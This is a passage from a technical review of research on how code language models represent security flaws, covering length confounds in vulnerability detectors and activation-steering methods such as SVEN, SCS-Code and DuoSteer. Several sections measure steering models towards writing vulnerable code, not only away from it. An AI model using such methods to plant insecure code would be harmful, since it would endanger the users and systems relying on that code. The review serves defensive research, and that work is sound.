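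Vulnerable functions in PrimeVul are generally longer than other functions. Bian and colleagues found that a rule using only length reaches an AUROC of 0.813 on PrimeVul's test set, almost as high as the 0.836 of CodeBERT, a small code model they had fine-tuned for the task. When they compared only functions of nearly equal length, the rule fell to 0.502 and CodeBERT to 0.670. If the safe functions in the Gemma study are ordinary PrimeVul functions, they are generally shorter than the vulnerable ones, so even heads that have nothing to do with security would be expected to show more concentrated attention on them. If they are repaired versions of the vulnerable functions, they would usbe usually slightly longer, and length would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Even then, if the model tends to call longer functions vulnerable, selecting only correctly classified functions could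 make the vulnerable functions in the sample longer than the safe ones again.

Al Atiiq and colleagues report no correction for length, and the estimated detection rates don't rule out length as the explanation. Flagging 35% of vulnerable functions and 6% of safe ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80, close to what length alone achieves. The similarity may be a coincidence, since this estimate depends on the assumptions about the 472 functions.

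Other detectors do depend on features as simple as length. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 23 measurements of a function's syntax, such as the number of loops or return statements. It reached an F1 score of 20.3% on PrimeVul, compared with 20.7% for the best of five fine-tuned language models. With a single measurement, it still reached over 90% of the best language model's performance. When Weissberg and colleagues changed the value of a measurement, the best models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount.

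One of the 23 counts is the number of `if` statements without an `else`, the usual form of a bounds check. Longer functions tend to contain more of these statements, so vulnerable functions may contain more checks than unrelated safe ones. A head that only detected checks would then detect more of them in vulnerable code.

The evidence on how function length affects language models' verdicts is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI tools for code, reports that F1 rises with function length in Java, C++ and C, from functions under 30 lines to those of 90 or more. But F1 also rises when a larger share of the long functions is vulnerable. Bian and colleagues also cite a study in which models detected flaws more easily in shorter functions.

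### Do other models react to a missing check?

Another study gives some support to detection by absence. Cichoń and Dmitruk's linear probes respond to code that patches add, which in C is often a check, so the activations seem to contain information about safeguards.

Models may not use this information to reach a verdict. If a missing check made a model answer "vulnerable", adding the check should often change the answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of 68 models gave the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function the same answer more often than they would if they judged the two independently. For 37 of the 68, the share of pairs they got right was statistically indistinguishable from the share they got backwards. Gemma 2 9B, a larger model from the same family, ranked only 50 to 52% of pairs correctly in its written verdicts, which seem to depend mostly on the text that the two versions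 share. Gemma 2 2B could work differently, but it would be surprising if a smaller model reliably detected missing checks.

Bian and colleagues describe a detector that does the reverse. A function in the SerenityOS operating system reads ZIP archives without checking the lengths of two fields, and the repair adds the checks. Their fine-tuned CodeBERT does not flag the original function but flags the repaired version. It also flags the original when they insert wordless comments as long as the repair. CodeBERT is older and much smaller than Gemma, so this is no direct evidence about Gemma, but it shows that an added check can make a detector flag code as vulnerable purely because of the check's length.

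### What a replication would need

The finding most likely to be correct is that Gemma 2 2B needs the 20 neurons to answer "vulnerable" on the flaws it finds. The head scores may also accurately describe where attention is concentrated, but they do not show that the model searches for safe patterns and infers a flaw from their absence. The 16% figure is weak evidence about the model in general.

Pairs of code lines that differ in a single variable could test the main claim. For example, `if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;` protects a later copy of `len` bytes into `buf`. Replacing `len` with an unrelated variable such as `pos` leaves the copy unprotected but keeps the same syntax and, with suitable names, the same number of tokens. A head that peaks equally on both lines recognises the form of a check, while one that peaks only on the first would be responding to something closer to safety.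 If detection by absence is right, disabling either kind of head should make the model call more safe functions vulnerable. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) already intervenes on attention heads in models that write code.

Padding real functions to equal length would be another option, but a replication that used only one kind of padding could mislead, because the result depends heavily on the kind. Bian and colleagues padded vulnerable functions to match the length of their repaired versions and measured how often CodeBERT then ranked the vulnerable version higher. It did so 83% of the time when the padding was sentences from real comments, 71% with unused variables, 51% with comments written by a language model and 28% with rows of hyphens.

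The ablations would have to cover all 472 functions, including those the model got wrong. If the model detects flaws by absence, the heads should show peaks on the vulnerable functions it mistook for safe and no peaks on the safe functions it flagged. Recording the margin between the two answers, not just the model's choice, would show whether an ablation makes vulnerable and safe functions harder to separate or only shifts both towards "safe". Each ablation also needs to be compared with ablations of many random sets of about equally active neurons or heads, and tested on an unrelated yes-or-no question, such as whether the function contains a loop.

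Researchers should also choose the components on one set of functions and test them on another, because the five highest-scoring of Gemma 2 2B's 208 attention heads will score high partly by chance. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the scores would show how high the top five scores get by chance alone.

If function length explains the head scores, most of the 208 heads should have negative scores, and the differences should shrink once the vulnerable and safe functions have similar lengths. Some of this would be easy to check because Al Atiiq and colleagues have put their data and analysis scripts in a public repository.

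## Steering code generation towards or away from security flaws

A detector can act only once the flawed code exists. Steering is meant to make the model write the `?` version of `find_user` from the start. Because anyone who can add a steering vector can also subtract it, most of the studies measure steering both towards and away from security flaws.

### SVEN's learned prefixes

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) describes SVEN, an early method for steering code generation towards or away from security flaws. SVEN leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains two short sequences of vectors, called prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. The model processes a prompt as if one of the prefixes came before it, so the prefix can influence every later token through attention. A prefix works somewhat like a written instruction, but its vectors can take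 any values, while an instruction has to consist of existing words.

The prefixes learn from the pairs in the SVEN data set. For each program $x$ with label $c$ (secure or vulnerable), a mask $m_t$ is 1 on the tokens that the repair changed and 0 elsewhere. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

$$L_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \bar c)}$$

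$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t (1 - m_t)\, \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the opposite label. In the fixed `find_user`, the `?` is one of the changed tokens. $L_{\text{LM}}$ makes it likely under the secure prefix, and $L_{\text{CT}}$ makes it more likely under the secure prefix than under the vulnerable one. $L_{\text{KL}}$ covers the unchanged code, such as the `return` line, and penalises predictions that differ from the original model's, to keep the programs working. When He and Vechev treated every token as changed, they had the least control over security.

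They tested the prefixes mainly on CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The security rate is the share of distinct programs that compile and in which CodeQL, a code scanner, finds no flaw of the type under test:

| Types of flaw | No prefix | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 9 types in the training data | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| 4 other types | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
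| 13 further types | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

In one task, CodeGen had to check an index before reading from a list of three numbers. It often wrote only `i < 3`, which allows negative indices. With the secure prefix, it almost always added `i >= 0`. A plain comment stating that the following code is secure did not control whether the generated code was secure.

A program can count as secure in the security rate even if it doesn't do its job. He and Vechev measured correctness separately, on HumanEval's short programming problems, where the secure prefix lowered CodeGen's success rate from 14.0% to 11.7%. We can't tell from this how many of the secure programs in the table also worked.

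SVEN's success also does not show that CodeGen already had a representation of security, because training could have found a prefix that works through something the model never computes by itself. A direction taken from the model's own activations is a better test of whether the model has such a representation.

### A security direction from a forced choice

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, computed such directions for six open-weight models of 7 to 16 billion parameters. Their data came from a public collection of synthetic pairs in Python, C++ and Java, with more than 400 pairs per language. Each prompt shows the secure and the insecure snippet, marked (A) and (B), and asks the model to choose one. The researchers append each answer in turn and record the activation $a$ that goes with it. The direction is

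$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, \text{secure letter}) - a(x_i, \text{insecure letter})\big]$$

The secure snippet is (A) in about half of the prompts, so the letter itself averages out.

In this design, both activations follow the same prompt, so its length and topic cancel exactly, unlike in directions from separate vulnerable and fixed texts. The two snippets can still differ in length, so the direction might partly represent choosing the longer one. The prompt also asks only which snippet the model chooses, without mentioning security, so the direction might represent "the better code" in general.

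Wendlinger and colleagues built a correctness direction from working programs and copies with subtle bugs, then compared it with the Python security direction. In Llama 3.1 the two are practically unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. They overlap considerably in the code models, where the similarity is 0.30 for StarCoder2 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

The direction found from about 50 pairs is almost the same as the one found from the whole collection. It also changes little between languages, with similarities of 0.85 to 0.95 between Python and C++, though only 0.58 between Python and Java in Llama 3.1.

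### Whether a model is "aware" of the flaw it writes

Wendlinger and colleagues claim that code models are often aware of vulnerabilities as they generate them. To examine this, they compute the cosine similarity between the security direction and the activation of every token in a program. Their published example is a pair of Python functions for hashing passwords, one of which uses the outdated algorithm MD5. The three tokens most aligned with the direction are all in the secure function, and the three least aligned are all in the MD5 version.

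If the two functions had the same number of tokens and the alignments were random, this would happen about one time in 64. That would be decent evidence if the example had been chosen blindly, but illustrations are usually chosen from the cases that worked. Supporting a claim about how "often" models are aware requires measuring, across many programs, what share of flawed tokens and what share of harmless tokens stand out.

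A model picks each token from the activation at the previous token, and computes the activation at `md5` only once `md5` is in the text. An alignment at `md5` therefore shows that the model represents something about the token after choosing it. To find an earlier sign, a researcher would have to look at the preceding tokens. Sternfeld and colleagues looked at the end of the prompt, and their result was modest and ambiguous.

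Even a signal that appears early might not affect whether the model writes secure code. Steering along the security direction does change what the models write, and in Llama 3.1 it has more effect than steering with random vectors of the same length. The share of programs that were both secure and correct rose from 49.7% to 52.9% with the security direction and was 49.0% with the random vectors. So later layers respond to the direction when it is strengthened. Removing it from the activations while the model writes could test whether they also rely on it without steering. If the model normally uses the direction to avoid flaws, its programs should become less secure.

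"Aware" is too strong a word until someone runs that test. The alignments are compatible with a model that can distinguish MD5 from a modern algorithm and writes MD5 because many programmers did. Wendlinger and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to coherence than to security, but this assumes that security affects the model's choice at all.

They also looked for "subconcepts", separate representations of different types of flaw. They sorted the insecure snippets into four groups: insecure use of `eval()`, insecure deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data), memory errors and missing input validation. They reduced each activation in Llama 3.1 to two numbers and trained a linear classifier on these, whose F1 score peaks at 0.72 in layer 14. The paper places the subconcepts in layers 20 to 25, after the general idea of security has formed, but F1 there is only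 0.44 to 0.48, hardly better than in the first layers. The classifier separates the types best at about the same depth as security in general. As with Melo and colleagues' probes for CWE types, it may only respond to what the code does, such as calling `eval()`.

### Effects on the code that models write

SCS-Code, the steering method that Wendlinger and colleagues built on this, adds the Python security direction to every token's activation at one middle layer. They tested it on CodeGuard+, a set of 91 programming tasks in C, C++ and Python with unit tests, and had two scanners look for flaws. They also pushed the models the opposite way:

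| Model | Security rate: unsteered | Towards secure | Towards vulnerable | Secure and correct: unsteered | Towards secure | Towards vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 62.8% | 62.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 66.5% | 65.1% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5% | 64.8% | 55.6% | 44.2% | 48.7% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 63.8% | 70.7% | 56.4% | 52.8% | 60.3% | 47.3% |
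| CodeLlama 7B | 69.2% | 72.0% | 61.3% | 42.1% | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 61.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 42.2% |

Steering towards secure code improves every model on both measures, by at most 7.5 points. Some of the improvement has little to do with security. In Llama 3.1, the share of programs that passed the unit tests rose by 2.9 points, while the share of passing programs that were secure rose by only 0.4 points. Tripling the steering strength raised Llama 3.1's security rate to 67.4% but lowered the share of programs that were both secure and correct to 48.4%, slightly below that of the unsteered model.

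The gains look smaller still next to other methods. Constrained decoding forces a program to contain keywords that developers have listed as safe for the task and to avoid unsafe ones. SafeCoder, a successor to SVEN, fine-tunes the model. These are the shares of secure and correct programs:

| Model | SCS-Code | Other method | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% | 59.2% (constrained decoding) | 61.6% |
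| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 60.3% | 62.4% (constrained decoding) | 63.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 48.2% | 25.5% (SafeCoder) | 28.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.7% | 49.0% (SafeCoder) | 50.0% |

The 48.7% for Mistral with SCS-Code comes from the paper's main steering results. The paper's comparison lists 42.2% instead, which is almost certainly a copying error, because all four figures in that row match those of the unsteered CodeLlama.

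On CodeGuard+, constrained decoding beats SCS-Code on both models, but it relies on hand-written constraints, and the team that developed it also created the benchmark. On CWEval, a broader benchmark that runs the programs to test their security, SCS-Code produces working, secure programs more often than constrained decoding, with 16.8% against 15.9% on Llama 3.1 and 20.1% against 19.2% on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The unsteered models reach 13.6% and 16.8%. Steering therefore helps on both benchmarks and adds almost no computing time, but about four in five programs on CWEval are still broken or insecure.

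A model can have a high security rate without writing working code. With a comment asking for secure code at the start of the prompt, StarCoder2 reached 81.7%, far above any of its steered results, largely because it wrote comments and no code. Only 13.7% of its programs were both secure and correct.

### Corrections that depend on the type of flaw

SCS-Code pushes equally hard whether the model is about to concatenate an SQL query or format a date. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, instead use probes to decide when to intervene. They trained a separate probe for each of the nine types of flaw in the SVEN data, with about 50 to 150 examples per type, and computed a correction vector for each type. While the model writes, every probe examines the current activation $h$, and the method adds the corrections of those that raise an alarm:

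$$h' = h + \alpha(t)\sum_{j\,:\,\text{probe } j \text{ raises an alarm}} \Delta_j$$

The factor $\alpha(t)$ shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens $t$ written so far. If the SQL probe flags the query in `find_user` while the model is writing it, the model gets only the SQL correction.

The researchers compared four ways to compute $\Delta_j$:

- the security direction for that type of flaw, as a difference of averages
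- the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest, taken from its weights
- the same, but from a probe trained on activations reduced to 50 to 100 numbers
- the output of a small neural network that sees the current activation, so that the correction can differ from token to token

They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The left half of this table shows how accurately the model labelled single functions when prompted and how accurately the probes did so. The right half shows the security rate of the code it wrote:

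| Size | Prompted | Probe | Uncorrected code | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51% | 69% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| 7B | 49% | 79% | 76.8% | 85.7% |
| 14B | 40% | 82% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

As in Wiryadi's tests, the trained probes beat the prompted answers, here by a wide margin. They also score far above the AUROC of about 0.65 that Melo and colleagues found for single C functions. One likely reason is that each probe has to detect only one known type of flaw. A probe for SQL injection, for example, can do well by distinguishing `?` from `+ name +`.

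Accurate probes did not lead to effective steering. The 14-billion-parameter model has the best probes, but steering improved its code by only 0.7 points. It had the least room for improvement, but the 3-billion-parameter model had more room and gained just 1.2 points. The middle-sized model gained 8.9 points, which the paper's abstract reports alongside a 2.1-point gain on HumanEval. These two gains come from different versions of the method. The version that uses a neural network produced the 8.9-point gain, and it raised the HumanEval score by 1.3 points, or about two of the 164 problems.

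Both refinements seem to matter. With the probe's weights as the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model had a security rate of 84.3% and solved 82.0% of HumanEval. Applying the corrections at every token, whether or not there was an alarm, lowered these to 81.7% and 77.0%. Without the decay, the security rate rose slightly to 85.8%, but the HumanEval score fell to 69.6%. However, the decay means that a flaw near the end of a long function gets hardly any correction. The alarms are also less reliable during writing than the accuracies suggest, because the probes learned from finished functions, and a check missing from a half-written function may come in the next line.

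Yu and colleagues also produced a failed version by slightly changing the order of operations, which left the average activation of all the code in the correction vector. The security rate dropped to 6.3% and HumanEval to 19.8%. The formulas for the working and failed versions differ only in that average, so what all code has in common is evidently such a large part of an activation that adding it again ruins the output. This makes it more plausible that the injections of average activations into Gemma 2 2B also acted mainly through the part that safe and vulnerable functions share.

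For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained SVEN's prefixes for the same models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the secure prefix lowered the security rate from 76.8% to 65.0%. In He and Vechev's tests, it had raised CodeGen's security rate by 33 points, so the training may have gone badly here. Or newer models may already write safer code than they could learn to write from SVEN's small data set.

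Which kind of vector works best is unsettled. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the difference of averages and the probe's weights gave almost the same security rate on the 7-billion-parameter model (84.0% and 84.3%). *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* reports that the difference of averages was consistently better. There is a reason to expect that. If both groups of activations follow bell curves with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has the weights

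$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\bar s - \bar v)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the probe away from directions in which functions vary a lot for other reasons. This helps tell the groups apart, but those may be the directions along which a push changes the code. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) applies the subtraction to weights instead of activations. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code, then uses each copy's difference from the original weights.

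### One direction for many repairs

SCS-Code uses one vector for all types of flaw, while Yu and colleagues use nine. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, examined how much repairs have in common. They had GPT models write 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, covering ten ways to misuse a cryptographic library, and computed how each repair changed a model's activations. In five models of 7 to 16 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 to 0.69 between repairs of the same type in different languages, and 0.10 to 0.13 between repairs of different types in the same language.

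That resemblance is weak, but it was enough for steering. Lu and colleagues scaled every repair vector to the same length, because otherwise the type with the largest changes would have counted 14 to 23 times as much as the type with the smallest. They then found the axis that best fits all the vectors. This direction had an average similarity of about 0.33 to repairs not used to compute it. If two types have only this direction in common, their similarity should be about $0.33^2 \approx 0.11$, which matches the measured value. Adding the direction while the models wrote code raised the share of secure programs by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points.

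Many of these repairs replace one value with another, such as SHA-1 with SHA-256, so the length of the added code can't explain much of the result. The ten types are less varied than they sound, though, because all of them concern cryptography and three have essentially the same repair, which replaces a constant with random data. The shared direction may not help at all against buffer overflows.

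### Whether insecure code is the easier direction

Wendlinger and colleagues report that steering a model towards vulnerable code is easier than steering it towards secure code. They base this on the forced choice between (A) and (B), where subtracting the security direction changed more answers than adding it did.

A difference of this kind can arise without any asymmetry in the model. Suppose the unsteered model chooses the secure snippet with a probability of 80%, and a push moves the log-odds of that choice by 2 in either direction. Then

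$$\sigma(1.39 + 2) \approx 0.97, \qquad \sigma(1.39 - 2) \approx 0.35$$

Steering the model towards secure code raises its rate of secure code by 17 percentage points, while steering it equally strongly towards flaws lowers the rate by 45, because the rate was already close to its maximum. If it had started at 20%, steering towards secure code would look easier than steering towards flaws.

When the models write code, which direction of steering has the larger effect depends on the measure. On average over the six models, steering towards vulnerable code lowers the security rate by 4.7 points, while steering towards secure code raises it by 2.7. The share of programs that are both secure and correct rises by 4.0 points with steering towards secure code and falls by only 2.6 with steering towards vulnerable code. In Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama, steering towards vulnerable code produced slightly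 more programs that were both secure and correct. The gap in the security rate may come partly from how the rate counts programs. It ignores duplicates, so a model that writes one secure program nine times and one insecure program once scores 50%. The starting rate of about 65% is a poor explanation for the gap, because a small push from there should have nearly equal effects in both directions.

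Results from the other methods don't support a general rule that models are easier to steer towards insecure code. SVEN's secure prefix raised the security rate by 33.2 points, while its vulnerable prefix lowered it by 22.3, even though the rate had more room to fall than to rise. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, the best correction raised the security rate by 8.9 points. Their attempts to weaken security lowered it by at most 1.3 points and raised it in two of four cases. But those attempts applied all the corrections at once, without the probes, and Yu and colleagues suspect that some of the corrections cancelled each other out.

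Al Atiiq and colleagues found that when Gemma 2 2B judged code, its answer was easier to move towards "safe" than away from it. In the forced choice, the model sees both programs and produces a single letter, which is also closer to judging than to writing. The difference in results is therefore not good evidence that judging and writing work in opposite ways. The vectors also differed, since the Gemma experiment injected whole averages and SCS-Code adds only a difference.

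Models also differ in which verdict they are biased towards. When asked for a yes or no, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B labelled 74% of secure samples correctly but only 23% of vulnerable ones, so it is biased towards "secure". CodeLlama 7B has the opposite bias, labelling 10% of secure samples and 64% of vulnerable ones correctly. If such a bias causes the asymmetry in Gemma, CodeLlama's verdicts should be easier to move towards "vulnerable".

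Code generation has no single default answer, but when a flaw consists of a missing check, steering towards it may be easier than steering away from it. To leave out a bounds check, the model only has to continue with the next line, whereas adding one takes a whole run of correct tokens, including variable names that a fixed steering vector doesn't contain. There should be little difference between steering towards SHA-1 and towards SHA-256, because both take about the same effort to write.

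A fair comparison would use the same model and vector for both tasks and measure the change in log-odds, so that the starting probability doesn't matter. For writing code, this could be the change in the log-odds of `?` against `'" + name` at the point in the query where the two versions of `find_user` first differ.

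## Attention heads that reveal insecure code and heads that cause it

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao measured log-odds of roughly this kind for individual attention heads. They wanted to know whether the heads whose activations best reveal a flaw also cause the model to write it.

Most of the work uses Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. The model itself wrote the data, which consists of 9,342 pairs of Python programs, one safe and one vulnerable. The pairs cover path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection (CWE-94, running a visitor's text as code), missing certificate checks (CWE-295, which let an impostor pose as the server) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502). Unsafe deserialization in Python usually involves the `pickle` module, which runs any code hidden in the data it loads.

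Pairs like these contain the model's own mistakes and no traces of a programmer's repair. But some of the vulnerable programs came from a prompt that asked for the flaw, so a difference between the two groups may partly reflect that request.

### Reading a head and switching it off

Each head produces 128 numbers per token. For every head and every type of flaw, Yan and Yao trained a linear probe on these numbers from 80% of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. These accuracies give one ranking of the heads.

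The other ranking comes from knockout, which is ablation of a single head. Take a task $x$ with a safe continuation $y_s$ and a vulnerable one $y_v$. The model's preference between them can be written as a margin:

$$m = \log P(y_s \mid x) - \log P(y_v \mid x)$$

The researcher sets the output of head $j$ to zero, computes the margin again and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_j = m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{head } j \text{ off}}$$

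A positive $\Delta_j$ means that the head normally favours the safe continuation, and a negative one that it favours the vulnerable continuation. Suppose a program has to load a user's saved settings, either with the harmless `json.loads` or with `pickle.loads`. The numbers are invented:

| Head switched off | P(`json`) | P(`pickle`) | Margin | $\Delta$ | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
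| None | 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.10 | | |
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1.95 | +0.85 | 71% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −1.10 | 74% |
| C | 0.18 | 0.54 | −1.10 | 0.00 | 92% |

Head C has the best probe, but the head has no effect on the model's choice. As with `md5` in the password example, the probe may detect `pickle.loads` only after the model has written it.

Knockout can miss heads that matter. If two heads do the same job, switching off only one may change nothing, and Yan and Yao acknowledge that they did not measure such interactions. Program length can also distort a margin that adds up log-probabilities over whole programs. If a knockout makes every token slightly less likely, the longer program's total falls more, so a head that helps the model write code in general would seem to favour whichever version is longer.

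### Two rankings that hardly agree

For each type of flaw, Yan and Yao switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of switching off the head stayed within 0.072 of zero for every type. The head with the largest effect ranked between about 65th and 250th in probe accuracy, depending on the type, so a search limited to the top 50 would have missed it for all five types. This could be chance rather than a tendency for causal heads to have less accurate probes. If the strongest head were equally likely to hold any of the 256 ranks, all five would fall outside the top 50 about one time in three.

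The experiment switched off only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024. Within that group, a head's exact rank is almost no help in predicting its effect on security. This may be partly due to noise, because the published counts for three of the types are about 400 pairs, which would leave about 80 for testing, too few to rank heads of similar accuracy reliably. The pattern could differ across all 1,024 heads. If most of the untested heads have no effect on security, a good probe does make an effect more likely, and the overall correlation would be higher. The heads with the strongest effects could also be among the untested ones.

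The same mismatch appears outside code. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe and by effect on the model's answer, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that appeared in both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones.

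Information can also be readable in the same part of a model where it affects behavior. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B separated two kinds of task perfectly at all 32 layers because the tasks used different words, so its accuracy could not be used to choose a layer. A probe restricted to a single direction was perfect at layer 5, where pushing activations along that direction also had the largest effect. But that probe did well in about half of the layers, so only the intervention distinguished layer 5 from the others.

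### Steering at the two sets of heads

Yan and Yao then tested whether the choice of heads affects the code the model writes. They computed a security vector for each head, again as a difference of averages. They added these vectors either at the heads where probes worked best or at the heads whose knockout had the strongest effects, usually 32 or 64 heads at a time.

The test tasks came from SecCodePLT. CodeQL determined whether a program was vulnerable, and GPT-4.1 judged whether it did its job. The joint score multiplies the share of secure programs by the share of working ones:

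| Type of flaw | Vulnerable: unsteered | Best-probing heads | Causal heads | Joint score: unsteered | Best-probing heads | Causal heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% | 48.9 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 40.7 | 42.4 | 64.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% | 12.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Certificate checks | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 38.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
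| Deserialization | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% | 20.8 | 54.0 | 44.1 |

Steering the causal heads produces fewer vulnerable programs than steering the best-probing heads for all five vulnerability types, and far fewer for cross-site scripting. This supports the knockout ranking. But the best-probing heads do better for three of the five types on the joint score, which Yan and Yao treat as the main measure, so their table doesn't show that causal heads are generally the better place to steer.

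The comparison is also uneven because each method appears with the settings that gave it the best joint score. For cross-site scripting, the push was half as strong at the best-probing heads as at the causal heads. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) cautions more generally that a successful change at a component singled out by an analysis doesn't show that it was the best place for the change.

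### Why security cost correctness

Applying the security vector at the causal heads reduced the share of working programs from 72.9% to 54.3% for path traversal and from 25.5% to 9.8% for code injection. Yan and Yao suggest that these heads also help produce working code, so pushing them towards security interferes with that function too.

The vector itself might also be causing the loss of correctness. If the safe training programs were broken more often than the vulnerable ones, their average would partly represent broken code. The measurements fit this explanation for path traversal and cross-site scripting, where the security vector points slightly away from correctness (cosine similarities of −0.20 and −0.12), but not for code injection, where the similarity is +0.15 and correctness still collapsed.

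Other ways of changing a model can also reduce its general ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, made small permanent changes to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. One method, DINM, raised the security rate from 68.6% to 81.2% but lowered the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt from 38.1% to 24.0%. Another, UltraEdit, raised the security rate to 71.9% with no loss on HumanEval. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces the loss of general ability in one kind of steering to attention shifting to the wrong tokens. That kind of steering changes what heads search for, whereas Yan and Yao change what heads pass on, so the explanation may not apply to their method.

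### DuoSteer's second vector

Yan and Yao's remedy, DuoSteer, adds a correctness vector. It comes from pairs in which both programs are safe but only one works, so whatever the model represents about security should largely cancel. They look for the heads that matter most for correctness and push each set separately. If $z_j$ is the output of head $j$, $S$ the set of heads for security and $C$ the set for correctness, then

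$$z_j' = z_j + \alpha_s\, v^{\text{sec}}_j\,[\,j \in S\,] + \alpha_c\, v^{\text{corr}}_j\,[\,j \in C\,]$$

A bracket is 1 if the head belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. The few heads in both sets receive both vectors.

Yan and Yao tried a simpler design with one vector pointing from vulnerable, broken programs to safe, working ones. It scored lower than DuoSteer for all five types. With one vector, strengthening the push for security also strengthens the push for correctness, and at higher strengths the model wrote nothing or repeated itself.

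These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Type of flaw | Vulnerable: unsteered | Security vector only | DuoSteer | Working: unsteered | Security vector only | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 27.1% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 17.6% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 9.8% | 27.5% |
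| Certificate checks | 5.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Deserialization | 64.7% | 19.6% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 54.9% | 94.1% |

For deserialization, the unsteered model wrote a vulnerable program in almost two thirds of the tasks, and with DuoSteer it wrote none. The share of working programs also rose, and the joint score increased from 20.8 to 94.1. That increase doesn't depend on how the score is calculated, because only 35.3% of the unsteered programs were secure, so no more than that could have been both secure and working.

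For cross-site scripting, DuoSteer lowered correctness by 7.9 points, from 90.2% in the unsteered model to 82.3%. That was a rise only relative to the security vector alone, which had lowered correctness to 78.4%. SecCodePLT's unit tests show a loss of the same size, from 86.3% to 78.4%. In exchange, the share of vulnerable programs fell by 51 points, a trade-off most developers would accept.

On path traversal, the joint score is 43.0 with DuoSteer, below the 48.9 without steering. On certificate checks, adding the second vector changed nothing. The security vector alone had already raised correctness by 19.6 points without making the code more secure, so it probably doesn't represent security there.

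The paper's abstract gives the average reduction in vulnerable programs as 26.9%, but the table gives 26.1 percentage points. The higher figure results only from counting the 1.9-point increase for certificate checks as a decrease. Deserialization and cross-site scripting account for almost all of the average reduction.

### Why some types respond and others don't

Yan and Yao offer an explanation based on the training pairs. Steering reduced a type of flaw most when many of the safe programs were moderately restructured versions of the vulnerable ones, rather than tiny edits or complete rewrites. The rank correlation is 0.90, but it covers only five types of flaw. The vulnerability rate without steering predicts the order even better, because the more often the unsteered model wrote a type of flaw, the more points steering removed, without exception. Much of the pattern could simply reflect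 that the more common flaws had more room for improvement.

Room can't fully explain the results, since DuoSteer removed all of the deserialization flaws but only about a tenth of the path traversal flaws. The kind of repair may also matter. In 71% of the deserialization pairs, the safe program replaces a dangerous function with a safer one, and most of these replacements are similar, so one fixed vector can encode "use something other than `pickle`". For path traversal, 64% of the pairs have no single recognisable kind of repair, so their average may not correspond to any repair the model could write.

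### Hints and fine-tuning as alternatives

Two methods that don't use steering served as comparisons. In one, the prompt includes a list of pitfalls for the type of flaw. The other fine-tunes the whole model on 5,000 safe, working programs.

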